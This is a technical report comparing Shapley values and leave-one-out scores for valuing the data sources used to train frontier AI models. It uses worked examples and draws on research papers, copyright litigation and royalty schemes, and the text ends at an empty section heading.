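# Shapley Values for Scoring the Sources of a Frontier Model's Training Data

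## Training data sources as players in a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share it. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in the early 1950s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in 2019 to score training data. Each contribution of data is a player, the quality of the trained model is the joint result, and the rule divides that quality among the contributions.

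Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on text, code and images from thousands of sources. It is not yet known whether the Shapley value can score what each source contributed to such a model. No developer appears to have published a Shapley valuation of a frontier model's own sources. The evidence comes from smaller-scale work, including work on taxi-demand forecasts, small language models, preference data and image generators.

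### What a source is and who wants it scored

A data source is a body of training data that the analyst treats as one unit, such as a publisher's archive, a website or a licensed dataset. The mathematics does not fix the unit. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) allows a source to be a single example or a set of examples. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the data by copyright owner, and *ShapleyLaw* (2026) divides it by language. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits one web corpus of 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) into 24 topics, and then again into 288 combinations of topic and format. Topics are workable units for a developer choosing a training mix but not for a licensor, because nobody owns all the data on a topic such as health.

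Developers want scores to decide which data to buy, keep or use more of. At 288 domains, the mix that Baniecki and colleagues derived from their scores improved benchmark accuracy by 11% on average over the best competing nonlinear method. That result is for models of one billion parameters, with a single training run per target. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) estimated the value of candidate sources with a model of seven billion parameters, partly because repeated runs on a larger one would have cost too much.

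Licensors want a basis for payment. In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers trained language models on their books and newspapers. The culture ministry told the National Library to produce measurements that could inform a payment scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting study, which trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each and used 270,000 GPU-hours. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

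Regulators have so far asked for lists of sources, without scores. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what providers of general-purpose models must disclose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must cover public datasets, private datasets, scraped content, user data and synthetic data, and name the top 10% of scraped domains (smaller companies may name fewer). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to act against providers that publish no summary. A newspaper can learn from such a list that its site was in the training data, but not how much its articles contributed to the model.

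Scoring a source differs from scoring a single document in three ways. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the effect of one document can disappear in that variation. Wang and colleagues argue that this randomness matters little when each player is a whole source, though they expect the scores of very small sources to stay noisy. There are also far fewer sources than documents, but someone has to decide where one source ends and the next begins, and the scores depend on that decision. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang et al., 2025) shows that when each group of examples counts as one player, a group's score can change merely because someone else's data has been regrouped. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that existing valuation methods all take the units as settled before the valuation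 starts.

### Definitions

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) explains that turning a machine-learning problem into a cooperative game requires a set of players and a function that assigns a number to every group of players. Here the players are the n data sources, which together form the set D. A coalition S is any subset of D, on which a developer has trained or could train a model. The utility v(S) measures how good that model is, for example by its accuracy on a test set, or by its loss (prediction error) with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

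The marginal contribution of source i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in utility when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A source has as many marginal contributions as there are coalitions it could join, and they can differ widely. The two scores differ in which of them they use. The leave-one-out score uses a single one, the contribution to all the other sources together. It is the fall in utility when the developer removes i and keeps everything else:

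LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

The Shapley value φ(i) uses them all. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give the most intuitive reading. Imagine that the sources arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the change in utility that its arrival brings about. Its Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all n! possible orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1):

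φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of sources that arrive before i in the order in question. The orders are only a device for averaging. They have nothing to do with the sequence in which a model reads its data during training.

Many orders place the same sources ahead of i and merely shuffle them. Collecting those orders gives an equivalent formula over coalitions:

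φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the sources ahead of it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind. Because i is equally likely to arrive in any position, every coalition size carries the same total weight, 1/n. What a source adds to an almost empty training set therefore counts as heavily as what it adds to an almost complete one.

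When sources are added one at a time, in any order, the changes in utility add up to v(D) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. The Shapley values also add up to this total, which is one of the axioms that uniquely determine them. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to it.

### Two news archives and a code corpus

Suppose a developer has three sources: two news archives, N1 and N2, which cover the same events in much the same words, and a code corpus, C. Near-copies of this kind are common. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites studies in which 3–14% of the tokens in web collections such as Common Crawl appeared in near-identical form in several documents. The utilities, on an invented scale, are these:

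- With no data, the utility is 0.
- With N1 alone, N2 alone, or both archives, it is 6.
- With C alone, it is 2.
- With C and either archive, or C and both, it is 12.

The archives are substitutes because the second adds no value once the first is included. News and code are complements because their combined value is 12, while their separate values of 6 and 2 add up to only 8.

Leave-one-out scores require only four of these numbers. Removing either N1 or N2 alone leaves the utility at 12, so each scores 0. Removing C lowers the utility from 12 to 6, so C scores 6. The scores sum to 6, so half of the model's utility is not credited to any source. A developer who dropped both archives because they scored 0 would be left with code alone and a utility of 2.

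For the Shapley value, one writes out every order of arrival and notes what each source adds when its turn comes.

| Order of arrival | N1 adds | N2 adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, N2, C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| N1, C, N2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| N2, N1, C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| N2, C, N1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C, N1, N2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| C, N2, N1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sum | 22 | 22 | 28 | 72 |
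| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 12 |

In the fifth row, for instance, C comes first and raises the utility from 0 to 2. N1 then raises it to 12 and is credited with 10, and N2 adds nothing. Whichever archive comes before the other gets all the credit for news, and since each does so in half of the orders, their Shapley values are equal.

The coalition formula gives the same result with less writing. C adds 2 to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/3. It adds 6 to N1 alone and 6 to N2 alone, each with weight 1/6, and 6 to both archives together, with weight 1/3. The weighted sum is 0.67 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.67.

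The example also shows that Shapley values depend on how the data is divided into players, even when the text and the model stay the same. Suppose one publisher buys both archives and enters the game as a single player. The merged archive contributes 6 if it is added before C and 10 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 8, compared with a combined 7.33 for the separate archives. C's value drops from 4.67 to 4.

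### Choosing the utility

In the example the utilities were given, but for a real language model somebody has to choose what v measures, and that choice can change how the sources rank. Ghorbani and Zou argue that data has no universal value, because its score depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. They scored 22 British health centres as sources of patient records for predicting three cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative score. They hypothesise that this was because age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, while healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham's records did not differ significantly in age.

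Loss on held-out text is the measure of a language model's performance that takes the least compute. It varies smoothly, so it shows small differences even between small models. But it measures how well the model predicts one collection of text, so a test set full of journalism will favour news archives.

A benchmark score is closer to what customers pay for, but it is coarser, because a small model may fail nearly every question whatever its training data. Baniecki and colleagues therefore measure how well their small models predict the text of benchmark items, and measure accuracy only on the final, larger models. They built a mix of the same 40 domains for each of three benchmarks. The mix for the programming test MBPP raised the share of programming languages and software, and the mix for the mathematics test GSM8K raised the share of mathematics and science. The mix for HellaSwag, a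 test of commonsense reasoning, reduced the share of mathematics and code, so a code archive scored only on that benchmark would look like a poor purchase.

The utility can also be measured on a single output. Wang and colleagues define v(S) as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on S would generate the text or image a user received. They took a language model of 410 million parameters, pretrained on general web text, and fine-tuned it on different combinations of five collections that stood in for copyright owners. For a passage in the style of a medical abstract, the collection of PubMed abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and PubMed Central's articles also scored high. Wikipedia's value was small but positive, and that of EuroParl, which is partly non-English, was negative. For a set of mathematics problems, every collection except Wikipedia scored very low or below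 zero. Such scores suit royalties on individual outputs, but they give little information about the model as a whole. For that reason, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which deals with image generators, defines utility over a collection of outputs. Shapley values can also be applied to later stages of training. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), the players are preference datasets and the utility is the behaviour of the model after alignment.

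Whatever the measure, the empty coalition needs a value too. A language model trained on nothing produces noise, and one trained on a very small source does hardly better. Lee and colleagues point out that this is especially awkward for the Shapley value because it puts so much weight on small coalitions. Wang and colleagues suggest using a model trained only on public-domain data as the empty coalition, so that the copyright owners divide the improvement over that model, but the public-domain data then receives no score.

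### Shrinking the run or refilling it

The other choice is what "without source i" means. Developers normally plan a training run as a fixed number of tokens. Suppose N1, N2 and C hold 100 billion tokens each, and the full run reads all 300 billion once. If N2 is missing, the developer can shrink the run by reading the remaining 200 billion tokens once, or refill the budget to 300 billion by reading N1 and C one and a half times each.

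A source can score well in a game where removing it shortens the training run, and badly in one where other text takes its place. If the run shrinks, the source gets credit both for what its text teaches the model and for the extra training that its length adds, so a large archive of middling quality may score well. If other text refills the budget, length no longer counts, and the source is compared with its replacement. Useful text can then score below zero, because the replacement would have taught the model more.

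Baniecki and colleagues use a fixed budget throughout. They write that valuation usually captures the effect of adding data to a training set, while their coefficients capture the effect of moving budget between domains at constant size. They also centre the coefficients on zero, so a negative coefficient means that a domain is worse than average, not that it is harmful. This centring also means that the coefficients cannot be used as shares of a total.

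The Norwegian experiment made up for removed data by repeating what remained. De la Rosa and colleagues trained their main models for 64,000 steps of four million tokens each, whether or not the corpus included the publishers' books and newspapers. That came to roughly two passes over the larger corpus and three over the smaller, so they measured how much the protected material helped compared with one more pass over everything else. If they had shortened training in proportion to the corpus, the smaller corpus would also have had only two passes. The gap between the models would probably have been wider, since they cite evidence that three passes are still far from exhausting a dataset.

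Refilling also requires choosing the replacement text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the token budget fixed, replaced fresh text with repeated text, and found that the damage depended strongly on the domain, with a clear rise in loss for code, medical text and Wikipedia. Developers already make such choices source by source. The mixing tables in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, list each source's number of repeats and share of the tokens. Removing a source from a run of fixed length would mean setting those numbers again, and the scores would depend on the new values.

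Refilling is impractical for very small coalitions, because a run of ten trillion tokens would have to repeat a website of ten million tokens a million times. Baniecki and colleagues avoid this in their 24-topic experiment with a cap that limits each topic to about six times its natural share, which they chose so that no text repeats in the final run. But the cap excludes small coalitions, and the Shapley formula gives these as much weight as large ones, so the result is not a Shapley value. The researchers relate it to the Banzhaf value, which averages marginal contributions with different weights.

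The right version depends on who is asking. A publisher that wants to know how much its refusal would have hurt the developer should refill the budget, because the developer would have trained on other data instead. Shrinking the run is more accurate for several owners who pool private archives to train a joint model and have nothing else to train on.

### Why exact calculation needs 2^n coalitions

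Each source is either in a coalition or out of it, so n sources have 2^n possible coalitions, or eight in the example above. The number of possible orders grows faster, but different orders pass through the same coalitions, so we needed only eight utilities to fill in the table's six rows.

Computing the scores requires the utilities of all eight coalitions, unless the analyst assumes something about how utility behaves. In the coalition formula, v(S) enters every source's score with a nonzero weight, which is positive if the source belongs to S and negative if it does not. Each utility normally requires its own training run. For K languages, *ShapleyLaw* puts the requirement at 2^K − 1 pretrained models, since the empty coalition needs no training.

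Exact Shapley values require training 1,023 models for ten sources and more than a million for twenty, while leave-one-out requires 11 and 21. One of the seven-billion-parameter models that de la Rosa and colleagues trained from scratch took about 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, exact Shapley values for ten sources would take some 51 million GPU-hours, about 190 times what the whole Norwegian project used, and frontier models are far larger. With a thousand sources, the number of coalitions has 302 digits, so Shapley scores at that scale have to be estimated from a sample of coalitions.

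## The case for leave-one-out

Leave-one-out can score a thousand sources with 1,001 training runs, fewer than exact Shapley values require for ten. The developer has usually trained the full model already, so scoring one disputed source takes only one more run. Leave-one-out also avoids the problems of small coalitions, because it uses only the full set and the sets that lack one source.

### Decisions about a single source

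Suppose the licence for N1, one of the two news archives in the earlier example, is about to lapse. The developer will still have N2 and the code corpus, so if the only decision is whether to renew, the leave-one-out score of 0 is the right figure. N1's Shapley value of 3.67 includes what the archive would add to a model with no other data and to a model trained only on code, neither of which the developer is going to train. If the developer paid for N1 according to its Shapley value, it would pay for an improvement it already gets from N2.

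Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, call retraining without an example "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach to data valuation". They treat other methods, including Shapley-style averages, as approximations to it. That is too generous to leave-one-out, because the exact Shapley and leave-one-out scores differ in this report's example. Still, no other score corresponds so closely to something a developer might actually do.

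Lawyers and economists make the same comparison as leave-one-out. Under the but-for test of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In economics, the marginal product of an input is the extra output it yields while all other inputs stay the same, and in the textbook model of a competitive market, firms pay for each input according to its marginal product. A publisher who says its archive made a model better is making a but-for claim, and retraining without the archive tests that claim directly.

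Leave-one-out also finds harmful data, which Fu and colleagues list among the main uses of data valuation. A negative score means that the model got better without the source, so the developer can keep the model trained without it. A source with a positive Shapley value may still do harm in the full set, because it may help only when data is scarce. The developer does have to update leave-one-out scores after each removal, because if two sources both score below zero, dropping the first may make the second useful.

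### From regression diagnostics to influence functions

Statisticians were deleting observations one at a time long before language models existed. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed what is now called Cook's distance, which measures how far a linear regression's predictions move when one observation is removed. Analysts use it to find single data points, often errors, on which a result depends. They don't need to refit the regression for each deletion, because its effect follows exactly from the observation's residual (the gap between its actual and predicted value) and its leverage (how unusual its inputs are).

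Neural networks have no exact shortcut of this kind. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into modern machine learning in 2017, provide an approximate one. The idea is to change the weight of one training example very slightly, work out how the trained parameters would shift in response, and extrapolate to a weight of zero. For a model with parameters θ, trained on m examples, this gives:

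change in test loss if example j is removed ≈ (1/m) × ∇ℓ(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(j, θ)

Here ∇ℓ(j, θ) is the gradient of the loss on example j, which measures how that loss responds to a small change in each parameter. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives how far and in which direction the parameters would move without j. They move furthest in directions where the training loss is flat. The gradient on the test text then converts that movement into a change in test loss. If the result is positive, the test loss would rise without j, so training on j helped.

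Adding up the scores of a source's documents gives a score for the whole source. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it ignores overlap between the documents. If two documents are near-copies, removing either one may have little effect while the other remains. Their scores will then add up to almost nothing, even if removing both would make the model worse.

The Hessian is also too large to use directly. It would have about 170 quadrillion entries for a model of 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Fu and colleagues describe several ways around this. Researchers can solve for the product H⁻¹∇ℓ(j, θ) step by step without writing out the matrix, replace H with a simpler matrix built from gradients, or restrict the calculation to a small number of directions. In deep networks they also have to add a constant to the diagonal of H to keep the inverse stable.

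A more basic problem is that the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the order of the data makes no difference. Developers of large language models often train on each document only once and stop well before the loss has converged. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared influence functions with retraining on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and found a very weak correlation, as had several earlier studies.

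### Removal at one step of training

Their alternative is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out score, which other researchers had defined in 2019. It measures how much the final loss would have changed if an example had been missing from the training step that used it, with the starting parameters and all other data unchanged. In the terms used earlier, this shrinks the run slightly instead of refilling it, because nothing replaces the example in its batch.

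Calculating the score exactly would mean restarting training from that step. Wang, Song and colleagues estimate it by following the example's effect through the rest of the run. The example first moves the parameters by its gradient times the learning rate. Each later step then changes what is left of that movement, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss at that step. They call the result after the last step the example's data value embedding. It does not depend on the test text, so it is computed only once. Multiplying it by the gradient on any test text gives the example's score for that text almost immediately.

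On the digit classifier, these estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining. The researchers then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. The method processed about 668 examples per second, against 42 for the most efficient implementation of influence functions, and used about the same disk space. The researchers measured speed and memory in this experiment, but tested accuracy against retraining only on the digit classifier. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, which only approximates Adam, the optimiser usually used to train language models.

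In the language model, data had a strong influence very briefly at the start of training, a weak influence through the early and middle stages, and a gradually increasing influence after that. An earlier example has less influence if similar data appears later in training. The researchers' example is an early document on quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if many more documents on the subject follow.

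This is useful to a developer studying its own training run. In the experiment, choosing batches carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing so throughout. But it creates a problem for payment. If the model trained on N1 in the middle of the run and N2 near the end, N2 would probably score higher, even though the two texts are much the same. The two publishers would receive different amounts because of a schedule neither chose.

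### A single book in court

Meta has used a leave-one-out style argument in a copyright case. Thirteen authors sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books from "shadow libraries" and training its Llama models on them. They claimed, among other things, that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Meta answered in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that no market for such licences was likely to form. It argued that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance", so its value as training data is insignificant and cannot be determined.

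Meta's filings reportedly put the effect of a single book on benchmark results at less than 0.06%. The relevant passage of Meta's reply gives no such number and describes no experiment, relying instead on three paragraphs of a declaration by a witness named Ungar. The figure is therefore best treated as unconfirmed, and its meaning would depend on how the test was designed. Retraining a model from scratch without the book gives a leave-one-out score, but adding the book to a finished model does not.

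Even a well-designed test of this kind would show only that Meta could have left out that book without a noticeable change on those benchmarks. It would not show whether the book affected what the model writes about the book's subject, which general benchmarks may not cover. Nor would it show that books as a whole contribute little. If a thousand books each improved a score by 0.05% and the effects added up, the total would be 50%. If the books were substitutes for one another, each could score close to zero even though the collection was valuable.

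Other evidence in the case suggests that Meta valued books as a collection. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licensing, and the company first downloaded a shadow library to find out whether training on its contents was worthwhile. Meta wrote that some talks with publishers failed because the publishers had too few titles to make a deal useful. It also distinguished trade books from large news publications and platforms such as Reddit, which can supply a lot of text under one agreement.

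In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the United States District Court, N.D. California, ruled for Meta on the claim about training, but the ruling did not rest on a finding of what one book was worth. The court held that the authors were not entitled to the market for licensing their books as AI training data, and that reasoning does not depend on how much a book contributes. The judge, Vince Chhabria, also found that the authors had presented no meaningful evidence for an argument he considered potentially winning, that Llama's output would flood the market with competing works. In the same ruling, he described books as especially valuable training data because they are well written and hold together over long stretches of text.

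### Effects smaller than the noise

When a model is trained on thousands of sources, removing one book can change the loss less than changing the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. This makes the book's effect hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

Repeating the runs reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss between runs that differ only in their seed, and let δ be the true effect of removing a source. If the developer trains k models with the source and k without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). For δ to be at least twice that, k has to be at least 8σ²/δ². Detecting an effect as large as σ therefore takes eight runs on each side, and detecting one a tenth as large takes 800.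 For a thousand sources with effects that small, leave-one-out needs about 800,000 training runs instead of 1,001. Seed noise affects Shapley scores too, but needing this many runs removes leave-one-out's main practical advantage.

Using the same seed with and without the source removes some of the variation. The trajectory-specific score removes more by keeping every other detail of the run fixed, but it then describes only that run. A developer deciding whether to renew a licence wants to know how the source would affect the next model, which will have a different seed and probably a different data order.

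### Removing groups of sources

Defenders of leave-one-out reply that the developer should remove related sources together. If the developer sorts a thousand sources of equal size into 20 groups, it needs only 21 training runs. Each removal then takes out 5% of the data instead of 0.1%, so its effect is more likely to stand out from the noise. The Norwegian study tested groups of sources when it compared models trained with and without publishers' books and newspapers, and the effect of a single novel would probably have been too small to measure.

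Copyright law offers some precedent for this. When American courts assess how a use affects the market for a work, they consider both the harm from the defendant's own copying and, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, whether conduct of that sort would substantially harm the market. A test that removes all books is closer to the second inquiry, although it measures what the books contributed to the model, not what their authors lost in sales.

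Someone still has to form the groups, and leave-one-out scores depend on that choice just as Shapley values do. In the earlier example, removing both news archives lowers the utility from 12 to 2, so news as a group scores 10. If one publisher owns N1 and the code corpus, and the developer groups sources by owner, removing that publisher's data leaves only N2, with a utility of 6, so the publisher scores 6. N2 is now a group of its own and scores 0, although its text is the same as when it was half of a group that scored 10.

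Owners and developers will want different groupings, because a developer that hopes to pay little has reason to test books one at a time, while authors have reason to insist on testing them all together. Grouping by topic or by similarity of text looks more neutral, but someone must still choose the topics or set the threshold for similarity.

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, their scores may add up to more than the model's utility. News scores 10 and code scores 6, which makes 16 for a model with a utility of 12. The test also doesn't determine how the members of a group should share its score. An equal split seems reasonable for two archives with nearly the same text, but if one archive is large and the other is small and only partly overlaps with it, the developer needs another rule.

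## The case for the Shapley value

Leave-one-out scores can add up to less or more than a model's total utility, so they do not determine how to split a payment. Supporters of the Shapley value start with conditions, called axioms, that a fair split should meet, and prove that only the Shapley value meets them all.

### The four axioms

- **Efficiency.** The scores of all sources add up to v(D) − v(∅), the full improvement over the empty coalition. In the running example, N1, N2 and C have to share exactly 12.
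- **Symmetry.** If two sources add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same score. N1 and N2 score the same, whoever publishes them.
- **Null player.** A source that adds nothing to any coalition scores 0. N2 is not a null player, even though it duplicates N1, because it adds 6 to the empty coalition.
- **Additivity.** If the utility is the sum of two utilities, each source's score is the sum of its scores under the two. A developer that measures loss on a news test and on a code test can score the sources on each test and add the results.

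Symmetry and the null-player axiom are the least disputed axioms, but a publisher might resent the consequences of both. Suppose N1 sends reporters to events and N2 rewrites their stories. Under symmetry, the two archives still score the same, whatever each cost to produce. N2 also gets half the credit for news the developer could have got from N1 alone, which gives owners a reason to submit copies. Defenders answer that the score measures what a text does for the model, and that the parties can deal with costs and copying in the contract. Economists have also studied weighted versions of the value, which drop symmetry, as Kwon and Zou note in *Beta Shapley* (2021).

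### Why only one rule satisfies all four

*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) proves uniqueness by breaking a game into simple parts. For any group of sources T, the unanimity game of T gives a coalition a utility of 1 if it includes every member of T, and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine how to divide that 1. Sources outside T never add anything, so they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and by efficiency their scores add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|, or d/|T| if the game is worth d.

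Every utility function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with one coefficient d(T) for each non-empty group T. For a single source, d(T) is that source's own utility. For a larger group, d(T) is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside T. This determines every coefficient, so the decomposition is unique. By additivity, the score of source i is the sum of d(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i. The average over orders of arrival satisfies all four axioms, so it must give the same scores.

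In the running example the coefficients are:

| Group T | d(T) | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 6 | 6 |
| N2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| N1, N2 | −6 | −3 |
| N1, C | 4 | 2 |
| N2, C | 4 | 2 |
| N1, N2, C | −4 | −1.33 |

The −6 cancels the value that the two archives duplicate. News and code are worth 4 more together than apart. That bonus appears in both mixed pairs, so the −4 in the last row removes the duplicate. N1 scores 6 − 3 + 2 − 1.33 = 3.67 and C scores 2 + 2 + 2 − 1.33 = 4.67, as in the table of arrival orders.

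### The 2019 papers and the axiom that leave-one-out breaks

The two papers that brought the Shapley value to data valuation in 2019 were both written with payment in mind. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with a large American hospital, where patients would submit medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They argued that any rational group of contributors would expect to divide the full value produced by their cooperation, as the efficiency axiom requires.

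Ghorbani and Zou argued for the Shapley value on grounds of equity. They asked for the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions, said that leave-one-out fails to meet them, and stated that any valuation meeting all three must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor. That statement is wrong, because leave-one-out also meets all three. A source that adds nothing to any coalition adds nothing to the full set. Two sources that contribute equally everywhere cause equal losses when removed, and leave-one-out scores on two tests add up. Leave-one-out breaks only the efficiency axiom. Two years later, Kwon and the same Zou classed it as a semivalue, a score that satisfies every Shapley axiom except possibly efficiency. The axiomatic case against leave-one-out therefore depends entirely on efficiency, which Kwon and Zou call "not essential" in machine learning.

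Experiments also supported the 2019 case. Ghorbani and Zou looked for wrong labels by inspecting training examples from the lowest score upwards. Shapley scores required the fewest inspections on all three datasets, while leave-one-out did about as badly as random inspection on two of the three models. In another test, adding patients from a pool of 2,000 who resembled high-scoring ones improved a disease predictor faster when the scores were Shapley values than when they were leave-one-out scores.

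These were small models, and the players were single examples. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) scored 20 images five times, changing only the random seed. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so neither was usable. Scores for whole sources should be steadier, but the success at finding bad labels does not show that Shapley scores divide credit well among sources.

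### A royalty on each output

Wang and colleagues turned the 2019 argument into a payment scheme for generative AI. The players are copyright owners, and the utility is the log-probability of the output a user received, measured relative to a model trained only on public-domain data. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values, with negative values set to zero. The developer keeps part of the user's payment and splits the rest among the owners according to these shares. The developer could avoid scoring millions of outputs a day by scoring a random sample and applying the average shares to the day's income.

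Each test used four or five owners, so it required at most 32 coalitions. In the first, the researchers trained an image model on the WikiArt collection without Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on combinations of the four. The painter whose style an image resembled received the largest share, and a prompt that asked for a blend of styles spread the credit among the painters it named. In a test on photographs, with aquarium fish as the target, the shares fell in the expected order: aquarium fish, other fish, aquatic mammals, furniture. The language test used the 410-million-parameter model described earlier. The two PubMed collections scored highest for a passage taken from medical research summaries, which were not among the five sources.

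These results show that the method can recognise related data when there are few owners. They do not show that the amounts are fair, because there was no independent measure of what each owner deserved. The scores are also turned into shares that always add up to 1, so the owners' money is paid out in full even when a output has no direct connection to their data. In a test with four logo brands, the researchers asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four owners' data contained. The shares came out nearly equal, so each brand would collect about a quarter of the money. Wang and colleagues consider this a good result, since no brand gets a disproportionate amount.

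The researchers expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, but a frontier developer has thousands of sources. The startup Parallel has since launched Index, a product that, according to *Compensation Design* (2026), uses estimated Shapley values to pay publishers when AI agents use their work. Index does not pay them for training a model on that work.

### Whether data owners should share the whole utility

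Efficiency is unnecessary for choosing data. Kwon and Zou point out that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so a developer that wants to drop its worst sources does not need the scores to add up to a particular total. But *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) argues that efficiency becomes necessary when organisations that train a model together without pooling their data have a fixed budget to divide among themselves.

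But any set of non-negative scores with a positive total can be scaled to fit a budget. Scaling the leave-one-out scores in the example gives C all 12 and the archives nothing, which is a poor division even though it satisfies efficiency. Wang and colleagues concede that efficiency "loses meaning" once a scheme uses only the ratios between Shapley values, and they suggest that other semivalues might work as well as the Shapley value.

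A more basic objection is that data does not produce the utility alone. The developer supplies computing power and engineering, without which the sources would produce no utility. Defenders answer by making the developer a player. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, define a "composite game" in which a coalition has its usual utility if it includes the party that does the training, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues use the same construction to set the developer's share. *AME* (2026) goes further for image generators by treating the base model, the training images and the fine-tuning as separate contributors.

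In the running example, the developer gets credit for the utility of the sources that arrive before it. That utility averages 0, 4.67, 10 or 12 when zero, one, two or three sources come first. These four cases are equally likely, so the developer's Shapley value is their mean, 6.67 out of 12. The archives get 1.33 each and the code corpus gets 2.67.

If the sources contributed independently, the developer would get half. Overlap between sources increases the developer's share, because a partial collection then provides much of the utility. If a random tenth of a frontier model's sources gave 90% of its utility, and adding sources never made the model worse on average, the developer would get at least 81%.

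This share also depends on the assumption that nobody else could train the model. The axioms do not determine who the players are, and adding a second, equally capable developer to the example would give each developer 2.3 and raise the sources' combined share from 5.33 to 7.4.

### Why small coalitions count as much as large ones

In a 1967 paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". But a frontier developer does not form its training set at random. With a thousand sources, half of the weight in each source's value falls on coalitions of fewer than 500 other sources, although the developer may never consider training on so few.

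Efficiency is what forces this weighting. Let p(k) be the weight that a score gives to a source's marginal contribution to any one coalition of k other sources. Take a coalition S with s members that is neither empty nor the full set. Its utility enters the scores of its s members with a plus sign and weight p(s − 1), and those of the n − s outsiders with a minus sign and weight p(s). For the scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅) whatever the utilities are, v(S) has to cancel:

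s × p(s − 1) = (n − s) × p(s)

There are (n − s)/s times as many coalitions of s other sources as there are of s − 1, so this equation gives every coalition size the same total weight, 1/n. Anyone who treats all sources alike and uses fixed weights has to give up efficiency to count large coalitions more heavily.

Defenders can add that news gets no credit in the large coalitions. When only the last position counts, both archives get 0, whereas smaller coalitions show what either contributes when the other is absent. Kwon and Zou would weight small coalitions even more heavily because they give a clearer signal. In classification tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, good and bad examples had clearly different marginal contributions to small coalitions, but the difference vanished in large ones, which are closest to the real training set. These tests scored single examples,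 and whether the result holds for whole sources in a frontier model is unknown.

Making the developer a player partly meets the objection. A source then adds something only if the developer comes before it in the order, which is more likely when the source comes late. In the example, the weights on coalitions with zero, one and two other sources change from equal to 1:2:3, and C's score rises from 1.27 to 2 times an archive's. Wang and colleagues' formula loses this effect because it uses the larger game only to set the developer's share and divides the rest according to the original Shapley values.

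### What additivity buys

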